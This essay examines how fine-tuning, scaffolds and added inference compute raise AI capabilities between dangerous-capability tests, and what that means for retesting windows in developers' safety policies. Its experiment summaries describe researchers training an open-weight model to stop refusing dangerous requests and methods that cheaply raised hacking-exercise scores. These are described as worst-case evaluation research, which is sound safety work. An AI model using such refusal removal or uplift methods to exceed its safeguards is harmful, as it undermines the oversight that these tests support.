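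Until researchers can reliably express these improvements as compute-equivalent gain, developers have to track them by other means. The calendar is the simplest, since it requires only a date and outsiders can check whether a company has kept to it. But it doesn't adjust for how fast techniques are improving. One of the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the policy gives an example of what that would mean. If computation and algorithms together had been improving ninefold a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold a year. Over six months, the gain would rise from threefold to ninefold. These figures cover AI progress as a whole, not just post-training, but in either case a retesting window that suited the old rate would be twice as long as it should be.

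A developer could instead keep a log of new techniques, recording when each one appeared, who can use it, what it costs and which tasks it improves. An important entry could prompt a test the same week. Anthropic already does part of this, having begun to track gaps in its testing systematically after finding that some of its 2024 tests had lacked basic techniques. Someone has to read the research and try out the promising methods, and the log will still miss anything that attackers keep secret. The developer also can't simply add up the improvements, because they may overlap. If two scaffolds each catch half of a model's failed steps, using both may catch three-quarters of them, or only half if they catch the same ones.

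Rerunning a fixed set of tests on a frozen model gives a more direct measurement. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the January model and the tests it took. In July, testers run those tests twice, once with the January prompts and scaffold and once with the best methods available by then. Suppose the model passed 30 of 100 tasks in January, and in July it passes 32 with the old methods and 45 with the new ones. The new methods account for 13 of the 15 extra passes, and the other two come from chance or small changes in the testing setup. If testers had not rerun the old methods, the developer would have credited all 15 to better elicitation.

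If each run in such a comparison consists of 100 independent attempts, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two runs by about seven passes, so a gain of 13 passes is suggestive but not conclusive. More tasks or repeated attempts would reduce this noise. The testers also need to spend similar effort on both sets of methods and keep the test tasks out of any new fine-tuning data. As the reference model ages, it can become less representative of newer models. A scaffold designed for week-long projects may do nothing for an old model that loses track of its work after an hour, yet greatly improve the newest one. A developer could address this by periodically adding a newer reference model and running both for a while.

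Despite these difficulties, this is the only method here that directly estimates G(w), the amount a model can gain during the window. The estimate is a minimum for the period just ended, since other people may have found better techniques than the testers did. The result is also a number of test passes, so the developer still has to work out how much closer 13 more passes bring the model to a capability threshold.

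**A high score on an automated benchmark can trigger fuller testing.** Several of the policies that METR compares use benchmarks this way. Google may run automated benchmarks after a pretraining or post-training run. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, set its cutoff at 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If a model passed that score before Magic had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, the company would halt further development until it had them. The Emirati company G42 presumes that its model is safe if it scores lower than another company's model found to be definitely below the threshold.

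Developers can run benchmarks often, but the scores reflect a new technique only if they use it in the test. Magic checks the score at the end of a training run, so it would miss gains from a scaffold written a month later. G42's comparison may also rely on a result that the other company obtained with old elicitation methods. The EU's code of practice suggests a wider range of triggers for light tests, defined by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or inference compute. Unlike the benchmark rules above, a trigger based on inference compute could prompt a test when users start to run an unchanged model for much longer on each task.

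Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to estimate informally, before the next round of testing, how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. Such forecasts take little effort and can be checked later. If the company predicts that a success rate of 7 percent will rise to 20 percent by July, and it reaches 60 percent, then the model improved far more than the company expected, and its window or its buffer needs to change. The check works only if the company retests the same model rather than a newer one.

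Anthropic did not present these forecasts as reliable, but hoped to improve them until they could support judgements about risk. In October 2024, it wrote that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions about its safety buffer, so it relied on observations and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement with scale gives some reassurance about larger training runs, but much less about scaffolds. In the twelve-step task described at the start, a single change, allowing one retry per step, raised the success rate from 7 to 61 percent.

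These methods work better in combination. A log can show which techniques to try on the frozen model, and the measured gains can improve the next forecast. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, because the other methods depend on the developer noticing a change and deciding that it matters.

### How SaferAI scored the policies

SaferAI's December 2025 ratings include a separate score for how well each company accounts for post-training enhancements. To score highly, a company has to document how it includes these enhancements in its tests, or state how large a safety margin it leaves for later ones. It should justify the size of that margin with forecasts based on how quickly earlier enhancements arrived.

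In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 50 percent, Google, Meta and OpenAI 25 percent, and Nvidia 10 percent. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI scored zero. Anthropic earned its score by accounting for widely accessible enhancements when judging what a model could do, and Microsoft by promising to check for progress every six months. Microsoft's score looks generous, since its promise includes no margin for progress between checks.

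SaferAI scored the frequency of testing separately, and the results are quite different.

| Company | Accounting for post-training enhancements | Frequency of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% |
| Google | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon, Cohere, xAI | 0% | 0% |

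Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It scored 90 percent for frequency but did not describe how improvements between tests affect its assessment of a model. OpenAI scored zero for frequency but 90 percent, the highest of any company, for matching the elicitation efforts of likely attackers. Committing to regular tests is therefore separate from testing thoroughly or estimating how much a model improves between tests.

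SaferAI rated what companies wrote rather than what they did, and it acknowledges that its scoring involves subjective judgement. For example, it gave Anthropic 100 percent for frequency, a criterion that calls for clear reasoning behind the chosen interval. Anthropic moved to six months to avoid rushed and poorer elicitation, a reason that concerns how long good testing takes rather than how fast models improve. Anthropic was the only company to specify both a fixed period and an amount of compute, but it removed the fixed period two months after the ratings.

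## Calculating how much improvement a safety buffer can absorb

A retesting window is short enough if the safety buffer is larger than any improvement a model can gain before the next test takes effect. Checking this requires measuring both in the same unit. Anthropic expressed its 2023 buffer as a multiple of training compute. Three months later, Davidson and colleagues published a method for expressing the benefits of fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds in that unit.

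### How to compute a compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score on a task without the technique in question.
2. Measure the score of a model that had the same training compute and does use the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

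The third step is difficult because nobody trains an expensive model just to measure this number. Davidson and colleagues therefore searched published papers for small models that had used a technique to beat larger models without it. In one experiment on mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. Together they solved more problems than a model with 175 billion weights fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26.

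If there is no such pair, the gain can be estimated from the scores of models without the technique. In a later experiment, researchers trained a verifier on people's judgments of every step of a solution. Earlier verifiers had been trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The new verifier raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, the smaller model scored 52 percent and a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72 percent, a difference of 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Training the new verifier took about 0.001 percent of the pretraining compute, but people first had to label 800,000 steps, which would have taken thousands of hours.

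Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five categories. The table gives an example of each.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
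| Prompting | Examples that lead the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which explores several courses of action and reflects on failures | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

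Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues calculated were above 5 and many were above 20, usually using less than 1 percent of the original training compute. In a shorter summary, they give 5 to 30 as the typical range.

They warn that any single figure may be badly wrong, since they ran no experiments of their own. Their figure for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. This lowered its score and made step-by-step reasoning look more valuable. When they repeated the estimate with newer models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight sets of questions. The eighth gave no meaningful result because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

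A very high figure may only show that extra training compute does little for a task. For Minerva combined with a vote among many answers, one estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these results implausible. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. For many scaffolds, researchers cannot calculate the gain, because no model could operate laboratory equipment or remember what it did an hour ago without a scaffold, however much compute went into training it. The network break-in described at the start of this topic is close to such a case, and dangerous-capability tests use tasks of this type.

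These figures also measure how much a technique helps, but not how often new techniques arrive. The length of a retesting window depends on the gain per month. Davidson and colleagues left that rate for future research and noted that knowing it would help developers design safety buffers.

### Reasoning training as a single large gain

The biggest change since 2023 has been reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times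 as much compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100 across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their paired models. Data from two Claude models suggested that the training and the longer thinking during use contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of a little over 3. Epoch AI describes these estimates as highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

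Reasoning training also costs much more than the techniques in the 2023 survey. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model at about 20 percent of the cost of pretraining its base model, or roughly $1 million. A well-funded group with a stolen model could still afford that.

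### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

Suppose that post-training gains multiply a model's effective compute by g each year, at a steady rate. After w months they have multiplied it by g^(w/12). A window of w months is therefore short enough only if

g^(w/12) ≤ B

where B is the part of the safety buffer still available for such gains.

In 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. The limits below follow from these two numbers by simple arithmetic and do not come from Anthropic.

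For a finished model just below the alarm level, the whole sixfold buffer is available. A three-month window is then short enough if g is at most 6⁴, or 1,296-fold a year. For a six-month window, g can be at most 6², or 36-fold a year.

A model still in training has less room for post-training gains, because its effective compute may already have grown almost fourfold since the last test without setting off the compute trigger. That leaves a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5. The buffer can then absorb post-training gains of up to 1.5⁴, or about fivefold, a year with a three-month window, and 1.5², or 2.25-fold, a year with a six-month window. This worst case arises only if the company's measure of effective compute doesn't include post-training gains. If it did, the fourfold trigger would prompt a test before those gains used up the buffer.

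The last column of the table adds the month that Anthropic later allowed itself for testing and reaching a decision after the six-month date.

| Buffer left for post-training gains | Fastest tolerable growth with 3 months | With 6 months | With 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1,296-fold a year | 36-fold a year | About 22-fold a year |
| 1.5-fold | About 5-fold a year | 2.25-fold a year | About 2-fold a year |

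Doubling the window reduces the tolerable annual growth to its square root. This makes little difference for a finished model, because 36-fold a year is still faster than most estimates of post-training progress. But the choice between three and six months could easily determine whether the buffer is large enough for a model in training.

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to more computation, 2.8 to better algorithms and 3 to post-training enhancements. It called the last figure an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

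If post-training triples effective compute each year, it multiplies it by 1.32 in three months and by 1.73 in six. A buffer with a factor of 1.5 left would run out after about four and a half months, so a three-month retesting window would be short enough but a six-month window would be too long. Anthropic published the threefold estimate in the same document that extended its window from three months to six.

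If all three kinds of progress were steady, the total rate of 35-fold a year would increase effective compute 5.9-fold over the longer window of six months, just within a sixfold buffer. Anthropic did not draw this connection, and the match may be a coincidence. With the extra month for testing, growth would reach 8-fold and exceed the buffer. Steady growth is also an optimistic assumption for a single company, which can use up most of its fourfold allowance in one training run and spend the following months improving the result.

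### A forecast of post-training gains from 2024

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos gave a more detailed estimate of g in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of SaferAI's work on measuring risk. They wanted to know how capable a published or stolen model might become as people kept adding techniques to it. They counted only techniques that cost at most 10 percent as much as the original training and made each use of the model at most 100 times as expensive.

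They started mainly from the gains that Davidson and colleagues had calculated, added newer scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, and ordered them all by date. Because most techniques help with only some tasks, they scaled the gains down to reflect a hypothetical average task. For example, they judged that fine-tuning a model to use a web browser improved its question answering by a factor of 20. This and related skills made up about two-fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they counted the gain as a factor of 8.

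They also estimated how much a technique adds when a model already uses a similar one. They raised the gain from each added technique to an exponent between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the full gain and 0 means the technique adds nothing. Among the tools, they counted the browser first, at its full gain of 8. A method for looking up text had a gain of 2 by itself but did much the same job as the browser, so they gave it an exponent of 0.2. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3. The total for tools was therefore 8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3, or about 16. Multiplying the three full gains would have given 112.

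To combine the five categories, they ranked them from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They called M the composability constant and set it at 0.6, partly by intuition. By late 2023, their totals for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a total gain of about 45,500, whereas multiplying the five totals together would give more than 860 million. Lifland and colleagues calculated the total gain for a series of dates and fitted a line through the results. The total rose tenfold a year, so g was 10.

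The result depends heavily on M. The first two columns of the next table show the rates they obtained with other values of M they considered defensible, and the last two show what each rate would mean for Anthropic's windows.

| Composability constant M | Growth a year (g) | Gain in 3 months | Gain in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.45 | 6.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
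| 0.6 | 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.8 | 40-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |

If the whole sixfold buffer is available, a three-month window is short enough at every rate, and a six-month window is slightly too long only at the highest. If only a factor of 1.5 is left, six months is too long at every rate, and three months is short enough only at the lowest. At the central rate of tenfold a year, a factor of 1.5 would last just over two months.

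Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They published the work unfinished to get comments and described many of their inputs as guesses. The table of gains has at least one unexplained step, where the running total for data techniques rises from 30 to 134 at an entry that should have added nothing. Without that step, the same formula would put the total for late 2023 at about 19,000.

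They expected two errors in the forecast to roughly cancel out. Researchers were using more and more compute on these techniques, so part of the measured growth came from the added compute, which would have made the forecast too high. The forecast also left out techniques whose gains nobody could calculate, which would have made it too low.

A more serious problem is that the forecast was about one model improving over time, while the data came from many models. A single model may reach a limit. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any technique to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-2 could gain less than a factor of 10,000 on that task. By that standard, their own total of 45,500 for an average task is hard to believe for any single model. A rate of tenfold a year may hold for the first few months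 after a model's release, but it cannot continue for long. This limit matters less for a six-month window than for published weights, which people may use for years.

### How the forecast has held up

Nobody has tested the forecast directly. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) found too little public data on post-training compute to establish a reliable trend. Aaron Scher, who researches the pace of AI progress, gives another reason. Developers keep a base model for a little under a year and a flagship version for only a few months, so people stop working on a model long before they have found everything it can do.

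The forecast can be compared with later estimates of software progress as a whole, which includes better pretraining. These estimates measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Epoch AI published Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found rates between 16-fold and 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher expected 20-fold for the following year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that these were important limitations.

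If Ho's central guess is right, post-training alone could have grown tenfold a year only if nothing else had improved. Lifland's own later estimate for all software progress, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, was about 6.3-fold, lower than the earlier forecast for post-training alone. However, tenfold from post-training combined with Anthropic's 2.8-fold from better algorithms would make 28-fold, which is well within Scher's range.

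The comparison is imperfect because the later estimates follow a succession of new models. Some of those models took little compute to train because they learned from the output of a larger one, a method that doesn't help a model that is already the best available. On balance, the lower half of the 2024 range, from 4-fold to 10-fold a year, fits the later evidence better than 40-fold does. A 40-fold rate would put post-training alone above most central estimates for all software progress.

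Reasoning training, the largest advance since 2024, arrived six months after the forecast and provided a gain of about 10, as much as Lifland and colleagues expected in a year. But DeepSeek's version cost 20 percent as much as pretraining, which is over their 10 percent limit, so it would not count as a post-training enhancement under their definition.

### When gains arrive in jumps

The window condition assumes steady growth, but techniques arrive one at a time. If the only advance in a year is a tenfold gain, the average rate is tenfold a year, and the formula gives a 1.8-fold gain over three months, well within the sixfold buffer. But the model actually gains nothing in three quarters and tenfold in the other, which exceeds the buffer.

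Retesting more often cannot prevent a jump larger than the buffer, but it limits how long the model stays above the threshold before anyone finds out. If the jump is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next test is six weeks with a three-month window and three months with a six-month window. The developer would then have to choose a window based on how long it can accept the model being above the threshold undetected, and the size of the buffer would not help it decide.

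Jumps can also follow each other closely. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI trained o3, the successor to o1, with ten times as much reasoning compute four months after o1's release. That tenfold increase is not the same measure as a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Still, both models could have fallen within one six-month window, and a test at the start would have covered neither.

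### Whether gains multiply, and on which tasks

Evidence on combining techniques is thin and contradictory. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each new technique adds less than the last. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion weights. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Lifland and colleagues found the opposite on questions that each require several facts. They calculated a gain of about 4 for one scaffold, 400 for another, and about 1,850 for both together, which is more than the product of the separate gains. This is weak evidence that techniques can reinforce each other, because the calculation uses the scores of only two unaided models.

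The 1.5-fold remainder in the worst case also assumes that a technique gives the same gain after a model has grown fourfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) redefines compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, because a gain can depend on the size of the model. In its experiments, the gain from replacing an older design with the one used in nearly all current language models grew from 6.3 to 26 as training compute increased 30-fold. That was a change to pretraining, but step-by-step prompting has also tended to help larger models more. If a model's gains grow with its training compute, a factor of 1.5 will run out sooner than the formula predicts.

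Other gains shrink as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models were trained with eleven amounts of pretraining compute and then fine-tuned to solve puzzles. Fine-tuning on the answers alone made models of every size more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but when the models had sixteen attempts, the benefit was smaller for larger models. Fine-tuning on examples of worked reasoning gave better results over sixteen attempts than fine-tuning on answers alone, especially on the harder puzzles. A developer that measures gains on an old, small reference model could therefore overestimate or underestimate what the same techniques would do for its newest one.

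A single growth rate also hides differences between tasks, while a capability threshold concerns one type of task. When Lifland and colleagues reduced their figure for the gain from a browser from 20 to 8, they made it more representative of tasks in general but less relevant to a threshold for looking up dangerous information. The window has to be short enough for whichever dangerous skill is improving fastest. Lifland and colleagues eventually recommended measuring scores on the relevant tasks directly instead of converting gains into training compute, particularly for long periods.

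### If the buffer is not sixfold

The calculation also depends on a buffer that Anthropic aimed for but never showed it had. Its tests measured success rates on tasks, and converting those rates into a multiple of compute requires knowing how quickly they rise with training. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently predict its buffer.

An error of a factor of two in the buffer estimate changes the conclusion. If the true buffer was twelvefold, a factor of 3 remained after a fourfold increase in training. Post-training gains could then grow up to 81-fold a year with a three-month window, or up to ninefold with a six-month window, so either window would probably have been short enough. If the true buffer was threefold, training alone could have pushed a model past the threshold before the compute trigger required a test, and no calendar window would have been short enough.

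Anthropic has suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute for higher levels of risk. With a sixfold buffer, this would leave a factor of 3 for post-training gains, enough for growth of ninefold a year with a six-month window. Keeping the fourfold trigger and shortening the window to three months would allow growth of only about fivefold a year. If the true buffer were only threefold, testing at every doubling would still leave a factor of 1.5.

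## Experiments that keep the model fixed and improve what is done with it

The estimates in the previous section come mostly from comparing different models. A more direct experiment is to change one model's fine-tuning, prompt, scaffold or inference compute and test it again on the same tasks. Any difference in the score is then due to either the change or chance.

That difference can still reflect both poor elicitation in the first test and techniques that arrived later. In the earlier frozen-model example, the model went from 30 passes in January to 45 in July. Suppose a more thorough tester could have reached 42 in January with techniques already public. Poor elicitation then accounts for 12 of the 15 extra passes, and techniques invented since January account for the other 3.

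A shorter window helps with the 3 but does little about the 12. An attacker could already have reached those 12 on the day of release, and a developer that repeated its weak test in April would get about 30 passes again. A better assessment in January would have found the 12. Shorter windows may even make poor elicitation more common by rushing testers, as Anthropic found with its three-month window. Frequent tests give testers more chances to notice what they missed, but only if the testers use better methods each time.

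Most of the gains in the following experiments came from techniques that the first tester could have used.

### Post-training on one base model

METR (2024) gave 195 tasks to agents built on GPT-4, such as repairing a server, solving programming puzzles and looking up information online. GPT-4's base model completed 5 percent of them (±2 points) in a basic scaffold with only two tools. The June 2023 version, which had OpenAI's own post-training, completed 30 percent (±6 points) in the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold made about as much difference.

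METR then gave the June version tools for browsing and editing files, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38 percent, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

A developer normally finishes the first kind of post-training before it tests a model for release, so most of the 26 points would not arise during a retesting window. METR also had reasons to think the 26-point figure was too high, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had chosen tasks on which it expected these agents to differ. The later 8-point gain is closer to what a safety buffer has to cover. A small team achieved it with access to fine-tuning only through OpenAI's service, and METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained. It tentatively concluded that dramatic gains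 are hard to achieve once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent.

Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. A tester who started with either would have recorded a low score, and could later have mistaken the gain from switching to an equally simple scaffold for progress.

According to an Interconnects essay, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) raised the average score of its small open model OLMoE Instruct on a set of post-training evaluations from 35 to 48 in the model's second version, "without touching the majority of pretraining". The essay counts high-quality data at the end of pretraining as part of post-training, so the base model may have changed slightly. Unlike a better prompt, a better training recipe takes a developer time to work out, so this is a plausible example of a gain that arrives between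 tests. The essay doesn't report what the work cost or how many months it took, and an average over general abilities is weak evidence about any dangerous one.

### Cheap improvements on hacking exercises

Many cybersecurity tests use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden piece of text. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker with little money could raise a model's score on such exercises. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, and 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58 percent of the exercises with a single attempt at each.

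One study tested five types of improvement: more attempts, more steps in each attempt, revising the prompt after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign its scaffold. Without help from a person or a stronger model, eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36, raised the score by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, to above 81 percent. Revising the prompt was the most effective method.

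Part of this increase comes from counting an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, whereas the baseline allows only one attempt. Repeated attempts are realistic for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, but much less so on a live network, where a few wrong passwords may lock the account. Wei and colleagues found that the largest cheap gains depended on being able to start again, and that each additional attempt or step added less than the last.

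All five methods were available when the model came out, and eight hours of computation was enough to apply them. The experiment therefore shows how much a weak first test can miss, but not how fast techniques improve. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including developers' own tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none had involved revising prompts or fine-tuning the model on its own successes.

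### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, because it could not recall the weights afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knew how to run reinforcement learning and had at least a million dollars for computation, but could not train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker by applying OpenAI's training methods to a nearly finished version of the model.

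Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

Scores on several biology tests rose substantially. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. But most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. The model already had much of this knowledge, so a tester who left the refusals in place would have underestimated the model from the start.

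In hacking, the fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additional methods gained more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably be detected when making them on a live system.

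This null result deserves weight because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is less informative about attacks on whole networks, because every model tested, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. With a score of zero both before and after fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the model came any closer to succeeding. The hacking model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. Better scaffolds might correct some of these faults, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that theirs were basic.

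The fine-tuned models did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that threshold even after this fine-tuning.

Before release, OpenAI thus did much of the work that a calendar trigger would leave for later rounds. The same approach would suit models whose weights stay private, because the buffer would no longer have to cover known techniques. OpenAI's work could not account for techniques invented after August 2025.

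### More computation for the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how scores change when a model can work for longer. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in or after November 2025 benefited more than older ones.

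A run at the highest limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000, which a large developer could easily afford in its first assessment.

AISI's broader follow-up analysis, *More compute, more capability*, uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80 percent success rate, one recent model's horizon on narrow hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon of the best available models doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, successive new models would take about a year to achieve the sixfold rise that this model achieved with only a higher token limit.

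On software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and least when it gets little feedback. This may be why extra computation barely helps with medical questions. A low token limit is therefore a more serious flaw in a hacking test than in a test of medical knowledge.

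Time does affect inference compute in one way, because tokens become cheaper. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points on its hacking tasks. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. If the price of tokens halved during a six-month window, an attacker with a fixed budget would gain about 5 points without any new technique. The developer can allow for this by doubling the token limit at the first test.

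### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official test in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history in long games.

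OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised older moves instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The next models showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, at about $19,000. At OpenAI's "low" setting for reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, also with the adapted scaffold. ARC Prize has promised to report results with both scaffolds and to label each clearly.

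According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by explaining that official scores leave out company-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. That is a good reason to use a standard scaffold, but the purpose of a dangerous-capability test is to find out what a model can do for someone who uses it well. If OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for danger with a scaffold like the standard one, a three-month window might have corrected the result in October, but OpenAI's engineers already knew about both settings in July.

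### Different scaffolds on the same model

METR (2026) found that elaborate commercial scaffolds for programming had no advantage over its own simpler, general-purpose ones. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on software tasks, first with its own scaffolds and then with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. To judge how far chance might explain the differences, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of these samples, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

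METR's partial explanation is that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, but METR's tasks leave the model on its own. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thought that some changes to the prompts could bring moderate gains.

Yet Claude Code helped the same model elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code.

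The full paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds on one model.

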